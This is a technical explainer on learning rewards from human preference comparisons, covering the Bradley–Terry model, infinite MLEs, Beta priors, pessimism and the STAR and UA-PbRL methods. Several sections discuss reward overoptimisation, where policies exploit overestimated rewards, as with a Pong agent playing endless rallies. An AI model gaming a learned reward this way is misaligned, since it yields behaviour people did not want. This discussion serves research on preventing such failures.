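# Pessimism, Uncertainty and Priors in Learning from Human Preference Comparisons

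## Learning from comparisons, and what goes wrong when they are few

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, such as doing a tidy backflip or giving a helpful answer, the reward is very hard to define in code, even though people can easily recognise good behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also known as preference-based reinforcement learning, instead infers a reward from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Developers of language models use RLHF to turn text predictors into assistants, and researchers use it to train simulated robots and game-playing agents.

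Human judgements are expensive, so most behaviours appear in very few comparisons, or none, and the inferred reward is partly guesswork. A policy (the rule by which the agent chooses its actions) that maximises this reward tends to favour behaviours whose reward has been overestimated. Researchers have two main remedies, which are easy to confuse. A prior pulls extreme estimates towards the average, while pessimism lowers each option's estimate in proportion to how uncertain it is given the data.

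### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions that a policy produces, such as a language model's response to a prompt. Robot and game trajectories can be long, so people usually watch a short piece, called a *segment*. A *preference comparison* records which of two trajectories or segments a person judged better.

To turn such records into numbers, most work starts from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every trajectory a reward r and assumes that

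P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, people prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises this to 95%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. The exponential of a trajectory's reward is its *strength*, and the odds that A wins are A's strength divided by B's, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. A segment's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding 10 to both A's and B's rewards doesn't change them. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal a reward's absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

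### Fitting a reward, then optimising against it

The standard procedure has two stages. Stage one fits a *reward model*, a learned function that scores a response y to a prompt x. In language-model work this is usually a pretrained model with its output layer swapped for a single number. Given n comparisons, each with a winner and a loser, the *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE) is the reward function under which the observed answers are most probable:

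maximise over r: (1/n) Σ log P(winner preferred to loser).

Stage two trains the policy π against the fitted reward r̂, with a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* π_ref, typically the model as it stood before this training:

maximise over π: E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the new policy. It is called *reverse* KL because the average is over the new policy's outputs rather than the reference policy's. It heavily penalizes responses that the reference policy would almost never give, while the penalty for dropping some of the reference policy's usual responses is fairly small.

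The objective has an exact solution: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β). Because the reward is divided by β and then exponentiated, a small reward error can badly distort the policy when β is small. If the reward model overrates one response by 1, the odds of that response against a correctly scored one rise by a factor of 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

The deep-learning version of this approach goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The policy and the reward model trained side by side, with new comparisons arriving throughout, rather than with a penalty tying the policy to a starting point. Contractors compared pairs of one-to-two-second clips, taking three to five seconds per answer. With 700 human labels per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated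 robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels each, were more mixed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues already worried about overfitting, and took several precautions:

- They trained an ensemble, by default of three reward models, each on a random resample of the comparisons, and averaged the normalised outputs.
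- They held out a fraction 1/e of the data (about 37%) for each model and adjusted a penalty on large network weights until the loss on held-out data was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss.
- They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of any answer never falls below 5%.

None of these precautions is a form of pessimism. The ensemble's disagreement helped choose which clips to show people but never lowered a reward. The allowance for random answers limits the loss from a single contrary label, but the likelihood of a label that nothing contradicts still rises as the reward gap grows. Of these precautions, the weight penalty is the main restraint on the gap.

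The precautions also did not remove the need for new comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless, identical rallies.

### What more comparisons would fix

Suppose one person compares A with B and picks A. Then 1,000 people compare C with D, and 500 choose each. The next answer is hard to predict in both cases, but for different reasons.

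For A and B, there is too little data. If every win rate was equally plausible beforehand, a single vote leaves a 95% interval for A's true win rate of about 16% to 99%. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more comparisons would reduce. For C and D, the same kind of interval is roughly 47% to 53%, so the reward gap is almost certainly within about 0.12 of zero. The remaining uncertainty is *aleatoric*. It comes from randomness in people's choices (or, in other settings, in the environment), and another million votes would not remove it. It also matters little for training, because a policy that picks C over D loses almost nothing, whichever is better.

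An ordinary reward model cannot tell these cases apart. It outputs one number per trajectory, and, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, that number carries no measure of uncertainty. A common workaround is to train several reward models and look at how far they differ. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use such an ensemble to approximate a *posterior*, the distribution over reward functions that remain plausible after the data. They then measure the information that a new comparison would bring:

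information gain = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

For C and D, every model predicts about 50%, so both terms are about one bit and the gain is about zero. For a pair with few judgments, half of the models might give A a 95% chance and the other half 5%. The averaged prediction is again 50%, with an entropy of one bit, but each model's prediction is confident, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits. Subtracting this aleatoric part leaves an expected gain of about 0.71 bits from a label.

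Epistemic uncertainty goes away slowly. In the classical theory that Liu and colleagues review, estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

### Why maximising an estimate selects its errors

If 100 trajectories all have a true reward of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will average about 2.5, even though each estimate is unbiased. A policy that picks the trajectory with the highest estimate will therefore get a reward of 0, about 2.5 less than estimated on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the direction of the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here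 implies that the expected value of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest expected value.

The problem gets worse when the data are uneven. If 50 of the trajectories have plenty of comparisons and an error of 0.2, while the other 50 keep their error of 1, the best estimate averages about 0.45 in the first half and 2.25 in the second. The trajectory with the highest estimate will nearly always be one that people have hardly looked at. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reduces the problem to two actions with almost equal estimated rewards. The slightly higher estimate is far less certain, but standard RLHF still favours that action.

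How much of an apparent gain is real? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the estimate is the true reward plus independent normal noise. If the noise averages zero, the expected true reward is

average + (estimate − average) · V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of true rewards and N the variance of the noise. With V = N, half of any apparent advantage is noise. This is also exactly the correction that a normal prior applies.

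On this formula alone, though, true reward would rise more slowly than estimated reward but never fall. In practice it does fall, and *overoptimisation* is the point at which a higher learned reward goes with lower true quality. Gao and colleagues measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. Gold reward first rose and then declined. For best-of-n sampling, where the system draws n responses and keeps the top-scoring one, the curve was d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. It peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b.

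Gao and colleagues' gold model always marked the higher-scoring response as the winner, so the labels contained no randomness and aleatoric uncertainty could not have caused the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, ending training at an earlier point on the same curve without improving the gold reward at any given KL distance. They caution that this last result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far training optimizes the policy against the reward model but does not make the reward model more reliable.

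*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In its theory, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, so a sensible K grows only with the logarithm of M. The experiments, which again used an AI model as judge, varied M from 600 to 300,000, and the predicted curve fitted well. A plain log M curve fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. By the formula alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by about 40%.

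One important reason why true quality falls, instead of just levelling off, is *coverage*, meaning how well the data represent the behaviour that a policy would produce. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from one distribution of responses, and optimisation then shifts the policy towards another, including responses that were rare or absent in the data. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is little assurance of accuracy on these responses, because those comparisons come from the old distribution. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case outside RLHF. A model is accurate and calibrated on data from randomised treatments, yet the treatment it rates best achieves nothing, because that treatment lies where data are sparse. The Pong agent's endless rallies are a milder example of the same failure.

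*Pessimism* responds to poor coverage by judging a policy on a low plausible value of its reward rather than the best estimate. The simplest version, described by Liu and colleagues, replaces the estimated reward r̂ with r̂ − λs, where s measures the uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that a policy trained on the plain MLE can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds.

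Pessimism and a prior adjust reward estimates differently. Take two trajectories with estimated rewards of +2 and −2, both with an error of 1, and suppose that true rewards average 0 with a variance of 1. The prior moves the estimates to +1 and −1, while pessimism with λ = 1 moves them to +1 and −3. Both give the high estimate the same value, which is probably why people mix them up, but the prior raises the low estimate and pessimism lowers it. A trajectory with no data stays at the average under the prior and falls well below it under pessimism, so only pessimism favors keeping the policy close to what people have judged.

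### A test with a hundred labels

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studied both halves of the problem in simulated robots. According to the paper, the usual loss for a pair judged once keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. (For the same reason, the MLE diverges for a trajectory that has never lost a comparison.) Training stops long before the gap becomes infinite, but the reward model still becomes overconfident about the few pairs it has seen.

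The second half concerns *action values*, estimates of the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. Many algorithms learn these by adding one step's reward to their own estimate of the value of the action that currently looks best in the next state. The optimizer's curse therefore recurs at every step, in addition to the errors already in the reward.

STAR addresses each problem. It softens the labels by treating the winner as preferred with probability 1 − ε instead of with certainty. The ideal gap becomes log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.9 at STAR's setting of ε = 0.05. It also learns a second, conservative estimate of the action values using only actions in the agent's stored experience, and a KL penalty draws the policy towards actions that have high values under this estimate.

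In the online experiments, a script used the true reward to answer the comparisons. Three of the six tasks used just 100 comparisons, and the others used between 200 and 4,000. STAR averaged 94.1% of the performance of an agent with access to the true reward, while MRN, the best earlier method, averaged 69.8%. On Cheetah Run, where a simulated cheetah learns to run, STAR overestimated action values by 7%, compared with 25% for MRN and 32% for SURF, another earlier method. On a window-opening task with 100 labels, STAR's success rate was 65% with both softened labels and conservative values, 50% without the softened labels, 41% without the conservative values, and 10% with neither.

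The evidence for a large benefit comes from simulated judges who never make mistakes. The offline results, which used real human preferences and a fixed dataset, are much less striking. Bai and colleagues report a 29.7% gain on one group of benchmarks, but their averages show STAR only about 3 points ahead of DTR, the strongest earlier method there. On a set of robot-arm tasks, STAR did slightly worse than another method, IPL.

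The two parts of STAR also respond differently to new data. In the simple setting that Bai and colleagues analyse mathematically, the conservative value estimate never exceeds the ordinary one and equals it once the data include every action in every state. The cap on the reward gap does not change with more data. At ε = 0.05 it is 2.9 whether a pair has one vote or a thousand unanimous ones. Bai and colleagues found that a small ε worked best for tasks with many labels and a larger ε for tasks with few, so someone has to retune ε as comparisons accumulate. A prior does not need retuning because it counts as a fixed amount of evidence, which real comparisons eventually outweigh.

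## Ranking from few comparisons: how a prior keeps estimates finite

If every trajectory has its own reward, and no neural network shares information between similar trajectories, fitting rewards to preference comparisons is the same problem as rating chess players from their results. A trajectory wins when a person prefers it, and its reward corresponds to a player's rating. Ernst Zermelo solved the chess version in 1929, 23 years before Bradley and Terry's paper. *Efficient Computation of Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (Newman, 2023) describes a much faster way to compute the ratings and a simple prior for cases where Zermelo's solution fails.

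Sparse comparisons are normal in language-model training, as Sun and Shen point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). A response that appears in only one comparison has a record of 1–0 or 0–1, and neither gives a finite estimate. A reward network reduces the problem by giving similar responses similar scores, but it is usually trained on the same likelihood.

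### Why an unbeaten item gets an infinite reward

Let s_i = exp(r_i) be the strength of item i, and let w_ij be the number of times that i beat j. The log-likelihood of all the results is

log L = Σ w_ij · log( s_i / (s_i + s_j) ).

The derivative of log L with respect to r_i is i's actual wins minus its expected wins under the model, so at a maximum the two must be equal for every item. If an item has won its only game, its expected wins would have to be exactly one, but under Bradley–Terry every finite reward gap leaves some chance of losing. Even at a gap of 10, where the chance of winning is 99.995%, widening the gap still raises the likelihood. The MLE of the item's reward is therefore infinite, just as it is for an item with a 50–0 record, even though a single win could be luck.

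There may be no finite MLE even when every item has lost at least once. Suppose A and B have beaten each other once, C and D have beaten each other once, and A has beaten C. These results have no finite MLE, for a reason that *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives and that goes back to a 1957 paper by L. R. Ford. Doubling the strengths of both A and B doesn't change the odds between A and B or between C and D, but it makes A's win over C more probable. The likelihood therefore rises, and it rises again with each further doubling.

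Ford's condition rules this out. It requires that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from i to j whenever i has beaten j, the arrows must lead from every item to every other item, directly or through intermediate ones. Such a graph is *strongly connected*. This requirement, also called the Zermelo–Ford condition, is necessary and sufficient for a finite, unique MLE (once the scale is fixed). In the example, a single win by D over B would satisfy it.

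When the condition fails, the damage spreads to pairs that nobody has compared. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, sort pairs by the arrows between them:

- If paths run both ways, the estimated win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a path runs only from i to j, the estimate is that i beats j with certainty.
- If there is no path either way, the data leave the probability completely undetermined.

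So A is certain to beat D, although they have never met and the only evidence linking them is A's one win over C.

Careful planning of the comparisons does not guarantee a finite MLE. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that an item that wins all its games gets an infinite score, even if a chain of comparisons links every pair of items. Whether the MLE is finite therefore depends on the results, which are not known when the comparisons are planned. Analysts often drop the items that cause the problem. Newman removed three of 66 vervet monkeys from a dataset on dominance, and kept only the largest strongly connected group of national football teams. This is fine for testing an algorithm, but in training it would discard the trajectories that people have rarely judged.

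### A uniform chance of beating the average item

A prior needs a fixed scale, which the comparisons themselves cannot supply. Newman sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, which is the same as making the rewards average 0. An average item then has strength 1, and the chance of beating it is

φ = s / (s + 1).

Strength is now the odds of beating an average item, and reward is the logarithm of those odds.

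Maximum likelihood amounts to assuming a flat prior on r over the whole real line, which puts almost all the weight on extreme values of r. With a prior that is flat between −1,000 and 1,000, for example, only 0.5% of the weight lies between −5 and 5, where φ runs from 0.7% to 99.3%. The other 99.5% is on items that almost always win or almost always lose, and that share approaches 100% as the range widens. A single win is not enough data to outweigh this prior, though a well-connected set of comparisons is.

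Newman instead treats every value of φ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. To see what that implies for r, multiply the density of φ, which is 1, by the rate at which φ changes with r:

p(r) = dφ/dr = e^r / (1 + e^r)².

This is the logistic distribution. Its density falls from 0.25 at r = 0 to about 0.105 at r = 2 and 0.007 at r = 5. Moving r from 0 to 1 raises φ from 50% to 73%, which covers 23% of its range, while moving r from 5 to 6 raises φ only from 99.3% to 99.8%. Intervals of equal width in r therefore have less probability the further they are from 0. About 95% of the prior lies between −3.7 and 3.7.

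### The prior as fictitious games

The formula for p(r) splits into two familiar factors:

e^r / (1 + e^r)² = s/(s + 1) · 1/(s + 1) = φ · (1 − φ).

This is the probability of beating an average item once and losing to it once. So the MAP estimate under the uniform prior is the MLE after adding two fictitious games per item against the average item, one won and one lost. Newman credits this observation to Whelan's *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (2017). With these games added, arrows lead from any item to any other through the average item, so the Zermelo–Ford condition always holds and the estimates are finite.

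A Beta distribution generalises the idea. Beta(α, β) has a density on φ proportional to φ^(α−1) · (1 − φ)^(β−1), and the uniform distribution is Beta(1, 1). Converting to r multiplies the density by φ(1 − φ), which raises both exponents by one:

p(r) ∝ φ^α · (1 − φ)^β.

In terms of r, the prior adds exactly α wins and β losses against an average item. The values of α and β need not be whole numbers. Whelan mentions a 1993 rating system for American college hockey that gave each team half a win and half a loss. Setting α and β to 0 gives the flat prior and the MLE.

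### Computing the estimate

With these extra games, Newman's method repeats one update for each item in turn:

s_i ← [ α/(s_i + 1) + Σ_j w_ij · s_j/(s_i + s_j) ] / [ β/(s_i + 1) + Σ_j w_ji/(s_i + s_j) ].

The numerator adds up i's wins, weighting each by the chance that i would have lost, so beating a strong opponent counts for more. The denominator is the corresponding sum for losses. Newman gives the case α = β = 1. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) derives the general version for a method in which a neural network learns α and β for each trajectory.

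Suppose an item's only game is a win over an opponent of strength 9, which beats an average item 90% of the time. With the opponent's strength held fixed and α = β = 1, the item's estimated strength starts at 1, rises to 2.8, 3.9, 4.4 and 4.6 over successive updates, and settles at about 4.77, so φ is 0.83. If the opponent were average, the same win would give a strength of 2 after one update, and φ would be 0.67.

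Without the fictitious games, the denominator is zero for an unbeaten item, so a single update makes its estimated strength infinite. The problem is harder to notice with Zermelo's older algorithm because the estimate grows gradually. If an item has one win over an average opponent of fixed strength, each round adds 1 to its strength. Someone who stopped after 20 rounds would report 21, which reflects only when they stopped. Gradient training of a reward model has a similar weakness, as does direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model.

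Repeated passes of the update converge to the peak of the log posterior from any starting point. The peak is the only stationary point, and Newman proves that updating one item never lowers the log posterior. The proof uses the inequality log x ≤ x − 1 to construct a simpler curve that lies below the log posterior and touches it at the item's current strength. The update moves to the other point where this curve has the same height, so the log posterior there is higher than before unless the strength has stopped changing. Xu and colleagues extend the argument to any positive α and β.

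The guarantee covers updates made one item at a time. Suppose two items have beaten each other once and there is no prior. The update sets each item's strength to the other's current strength. Updating the items in turn makes their strengths equal immediately, while updating them simultaneously swaps the two numbers forever. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) show in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that simultaneous updates can fail more generally, and that much of the method's speed comes from updating in turn.

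On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Newman's method needed about 12 rounds to find the MLE, while Zermelo's needed 1,270. With the prior, Newman's needed 185 and Zermelo's 1,560, so the fictitious games slow Newman's method but leave it more than eight times faster than Zermelo's.

### One win against a hundred games

When all the opponents are average, the estimate has a closed form. Under Beta(1, 1), an item with w wins and l losses has

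MAP φ = (w + 1) / (w + l + 2).

Suppose one item has won its only game and another has won 60 and lost 40. The posterior for φ is Beta(w + 1, l + 1), which gives Beta(2, 1) for the first item and Beta(61, 41) for the second. The table also includes an item with no games and one with a slightly losing record. Its last column gives the 5% quantile, the value that φ exceeds with 95% probability.

| Record | MLE of φ | MAP φ | 5% quantile of φ |
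|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 (infinite reward) | 0.667 | 0.22 |
| 60–40 | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.52 |
| 48–52 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.40 |
| 0–0 | undefined | 0.500 | 0.05 |

The prior lowers the 1–0 item's estimated reward from infinity to log 2, or about 0.69, and barely changes the 60–40 item's. But the 1–0 item still ranks first on the basis of a single judgement. Ranking pessimistically, by the 5% quantile, puts the 60–40 item well ahead because it accounts for how uncertain the 1–0 item's reward is.

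If φ is uniform between 0 and 1 across items, the 1–0 item has a 64% chance of being the better of the two, and someone who only cares about the average outcome should pick it. But it also has a 25% chance of being worse than average, compared with about 2% for the 60–40 item, which matters if a bad choice is costly. The uniform prior may also be wrong. If every item's φ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and is uniform within that range, a single win raises its expected value only from 0.5 to 0.507, and the 60–40 item is clearly the better bet. Ranking by the 5% quantile puts the 60–40 item first even when the quantile is calculated from the mistaken prior.

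A stronger prior would also have put the 1–0 item below the 60–40 item. With Beta(3, 3), which adds three wins and three losses, the estimates are 0.571 for the 1–0 item and 0.594 for the 60–40 item. The order switches when the prior adds about 2.1 of each. But no prior that adds equal wins and losses, however strong, moves an item with no games below the 48–52 item, as the 5% quantile does in the table. This difference matters more than the order of the first two items when a policy chooses among thousands of behaviours that nobody has judged.

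### What the prior costs

The prior's most obvious drawback is bias towards the average. Against average opponents, the Beta(1, 1) estimate is a weighted mean of the observed win rate and one half, with weight 2/(n + 2) on one half after n games. An item that truly beats average opponents 90% of the time will have an estimate of about 0.83 after ten games and 0.89 after a hundred. The error is largest for exceptional items, which are the ones training is meant to find.

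The MAP estimate also depends on the scale used to find the peak, because changing the scale stretches some parts of the distribution and squeezes others. With the 1–0 record and the uniform prior, the posterior density of φ is highest at φ = 1, so a MAP estimate taken in φ is no better than the MLE. The density of r peaks at the value corresponding to φ = 2/3. The density of the strength s peaks at s = 1/2, or φ = 1/3, which rates the item below average even though it won. An advantage of using r here is that, with average opponents, the result equals the posterior mean of φ. Quantiles don't depend on the scale, and the 5% quantile corresponds to φ = 0.22 on all three.

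Whelan sets out four requirements for a fair prior. It should treat all items alike, it should give mirror-image results if wins and losses are swapped, its total probability should be finite, and adding an item that is never compared should not affect the others. In preference data, the second requirement means that asking "which is worse?" should reverse the ranking. Several published priors fail at least one requirement. For example, the flat prior has infinite total probability, and a Dirichlet prior on the strengths treats wins and losses differently. Independent normal distributions on the rewards meet all four, as do independent Beta(η, η) distributions on φ, but in both cases the width still has to be chosen.

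The uniform prior on φ makes win probabilities uniform only for games against an average item. When two items are drawn at random from this prior, one has a better than 90% chance of beating the other about 37% of the time, compared with 20% if the win probability were uniform. How lopsided real contests are depends on the subject. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) finds that social hierarchies tend to have more distinct levels than sports and games do, so a prior width that suits one kind of data may not suit another. Whelan points to a hierarchical method that estimates the width from the results instead of assuming it.

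The prior matters little when data are plentiful. It moved the 60–40 estimate by 0.002 and would move a 6,000–4,000 estimate by only 0.00002, so the plain MLE is then good enough by itself. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that the MLE's largest error over all items shrinks to zero under a wide range of comparison designs. Their bound on the error for a given pair depends on how well the comparisons link those two items and how well connected the whole graph is. The total number of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to whether the prior still matters. If a million comparisons are spread over two million responses, each response appears in only one comparison, and the prior has two-thirds of the weight when the opponent is average.

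## A learned Beta prior on trajectories with a risk-averse policy: UA-PbRL

A uniform prior gives every trajectory the same fictitious record, one win and one loss against an average trajectory. Xu and colleagues, who derived the general version of Newman's update, train a neural network to set a different record for each trajectory. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (UA-PbRL), combines this learned prior with a form of caution by learning a spread for each reward and training the policy to do well in its worst outcomes.

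The method is *offline*, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of trajectories and comparisons and never tries out new behaviour. Training has five stages:

1. A network reads a trajectory and outputs α and β, the parameters of its Beta prior.
2. Newman's update combines this prior with the comparisons to give a target reward for the trajectory.
3. A second network learns a normal distribution for the reward of each step, using these targets.
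4. A *critic* (a network that estimates future reward) learns the whole distribution of total future reward, and lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data.
5. The policy maximises *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), here the mean of the worst 10% of outcomes.

### Why some segments get one comparison and others a thousand

Xu and colleagues assume that several policies produced the trajectories and that people compare pairs picked at random from the pool. A policy that always takes the same path produces many identical segments, while one that moves through a noisy region produces many different segments, with few copies of each. Even if both policies contribute the same number of trajectories, any particular segment from the second will appear in few comparisons.

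The simplest experiments use a Gridworld, a small map on which an agent moves one square at a time. One policy takes a short route through a "risky" region, where a random action replaces the agent's choice 10% of the time. The other takes a longer route around it. Each policy generated 500 trajectories, and a script labeled 5,000 comparisons of eight-step segments.

In the first of three maps, the number of comparisons per segment ranged from 1 to 1,277. The 10% quantile was 3, the 90% quantile was 11 and the 99% quantile was 94, so typical segments had very little data. For example, if a segment has four wins and three losses against average opponents, a uniform prior gives a 95% interval for φ (the chance of beating an average trajectory) of about 24% to 84%.

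Counting works on a grid because segments repeat exactly. In continuous tasks almost no two segments are identical, so a network has to learn which ones are similar.

### Learning a record for each trajectory

The Beta parameters work like votes, with α for wins and β for losses. On a grid, Xu and colleagues' counting rule adds 1 to α whenever people prefer a trajectory and 1 to β whenever they prefer its opponent. For continuous tasks they use variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution q, the *variational posterior*, to approximate the true posterior. The fit maximises

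E_q[log P(comparisons | φ)] − KL(q ‖ Beta(1, 1)).

The first term favours distributions that make the observed votes likely. The second penalises moving away from the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), which is the initial belief.

Suppose a trajectory has won its only comparison. Leaving q at Beta(1, 1) scores −1. Beta(2, 1) fits the win better, raising the first term from −1 to −0.5 with a KL penalty of 0.19, for a total of −0.69. Beta(10, 1) raises the first term to −0.1, but its KL penalty is 1.40, so the total falls to −1.50. Beta(2, 1) scores highest of all Beta distributions, and counting wins and losses from α = β = 1 gives the same result. In general, if every comparison adds one term to the likelihood, the optimum is Beta(1 + wins, 1 + losses).

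The objective printed in the paper differs from this in two ways. First, it uses −log φ for a loss instead of log(1 − φ), the log-probability of losing. Wins and losses would then cancel, so an even record would give the same prior as no record. A trajectory with one more loss than wins would have no finite optimum, because the objective grows without bound as α approaches zero. The term is probably a misprint, since the counting rule treats losses normally. Second, the printed objective averages over comparisons instead of summing them. Taken literally, that would give records of 3–2 and 300–200 the same prior, whereas Xu and colleagues intend more votes to make the distribution sharper.

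The paper lists a "regularizer weight" of 0.1 for the Beta network, presumably the weight on the KL term. If so, and if the loss sums over comparisons, the optimum becomes Beta(1 + 10 × wins, 1 + 10 × losses), so one win would count as ten.

### The same comparisons count twice

Stage one uses the comparisons to set α and β, and stage two adds the same comparisons again as real games. With the counting rule and average opponents, a trajectory with w wins and l losses gets

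φ = (1 + 2w) / (2 + 2w + 2l).

A 1–0 record gives 3/4, compared with 2/3 under a fixed uniform prior. For a 60–40 record, the estimate hardly changes, from 0.598 to 0.599. So using the data twice most affects the trajectories with the least data, and it weakens the shrinkage that protects against a lucky win. It also makes the posterior too narrow, as if everyone had answered every question twice. If the KL weight of 0.1 works as described above, the 1–0 record gives 12/13, or about 0.92.

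A learned prior still has an advantage over a fixed one. If a segment has only one comparison but closely resembles segments with hundreds, the network can use people's preferences about those segments. A cleaner design would set a segment's α and β from other segments' comparisons only, which would keep this advantage without counting the segment's own comparisons twice.

The network has another weakness when data are sparse, because its training objective treats every win alike, whether the opponent was strong or weak. Newman's update accounts for the opponent's strength, but it uses a prior that was learned without that adjustment. Differences in opponent strength tend to average out over hundreds of random opponents, but a segment with three comparisons may have faced only weak ones.

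The learned prior is also strong for trajectories with many comparisons and weak for those with few. For a 60–40 record, the counting rule adds 61 fictitious wins and 41 fictitious losses, which hold the reward near 0.40. For a 1–0 record, it adds only two wins and one loss. To restrain rarely compared trajectories, the prior would have to be strong for them and centred on the average. A trajectory with no comparisons stays at Beta(1, 1), with an average reward. Any caution about rarely compared trajectories must therefore come from the later stages, through the spread of the rewards and the focus on bad outcomes.

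*Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* (Miao et al., 2025) uses an informative Beta prior without those stages to train a robot policy directly from preferences.

### Where the reward's spread comes from

The reward model is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It reads a segment in order and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each step's reward. In each training iteration, the model samples a reward for every step and adds up the rewards, discounting later ones. Newman's update then runs K times from that total, using the learned α and β, to produce a target. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the sampled total and the target.

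This should teach the model good mean rewards, but it's much less clear that σ will measure uncertainty, because the update converges to a single answer from any starting point. With enough repetitions, every sample would have the same target, however weak the evidence behind it.

Xu and colleagues answer that K is finite, so samples that start in different places end in slightly different places, which they describe as distinct points within the posterior. They add that larger α and β leave less variation among these points, so the variation reflects the posterior's width. This holds in some cases. For example, if a trajectory's one win was against an opponent of strength 9, raising α and β from 1 to 10 makes the updates converge faster.

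But the variation mostly reflects how quickly the update converges, not how much data there is. When all opponents are average, one update gives the final strength, (α + w)/(β + l), from any starting point. The targets then don't vary at all, whether the record is 1–0 or 60–40.

Another problem is that the squared loss favors a small σ. If the target doesn't depend on the random part of the sample, the average loss is the squared error of the mean plus σ², which is smallest at σ = 0. If the target moves part of the way with the sample, a smaller σ still lowers the loss. Yet the trained models have clearly larger σ in risky regions, possibly because rare states receive fewer training updates and their σ has had less time to shrink. If so, σ would still be a rough sign of scarce data, but its size would depend on how long training lasted.

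### A critic and a policy for bad outcomes

An ordinary critic estimates the average total reward that follows an action. UA-PbRL uses a *distributional* critic, which estimates quantiles of that total (32 in the robot tasks). The design comes from CODAC, which Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) introduced in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* for problems with known rewards.

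CODAC adds a penalty to the critic's training loss. The penalty lowers all the quantiles for actions that a reward-seeking policy would choose, and raises them for actions in the data. In the theoretical version, the size of the reduction depends on

(policy's probability of the action − its share of the data) / its share of the data.

If a policy takes each of two actions half the time, and the first makes up 50% of the data and the second 1%, the values are 0 for the first and 49 for the second. Ma and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and a large enough penalty, the estimated quantiles are no higher than the true ones with high probability. On three standard robot datasets, removing the penalty lowered normalised scores from 94–112 to 6–26.

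This pessimism is about actions, not preferences. An action that makes up 50% of the data gets no reduction even if nobody ever compared the trajectories containing it. In UA-PbRL, uncertainty about preferences affects the critic only through the sampled rewards.

The last stage trains the policy on CVaR. If a policy earns 60 in nine episodes out of ten and −60 in the tenth, its average is 48 but its CVaR at the 10% level is −60. For a normal distribution, this CVaR is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations, which has the same form as the simple pessimistic reward r̂ − λs with λ = 1.755. The resemblance depends on what the standard deviation measures. Pessimism about missing data should fade as comparisons accumulate, while the CVaR of a noisy route stays low however many comparisons people make.

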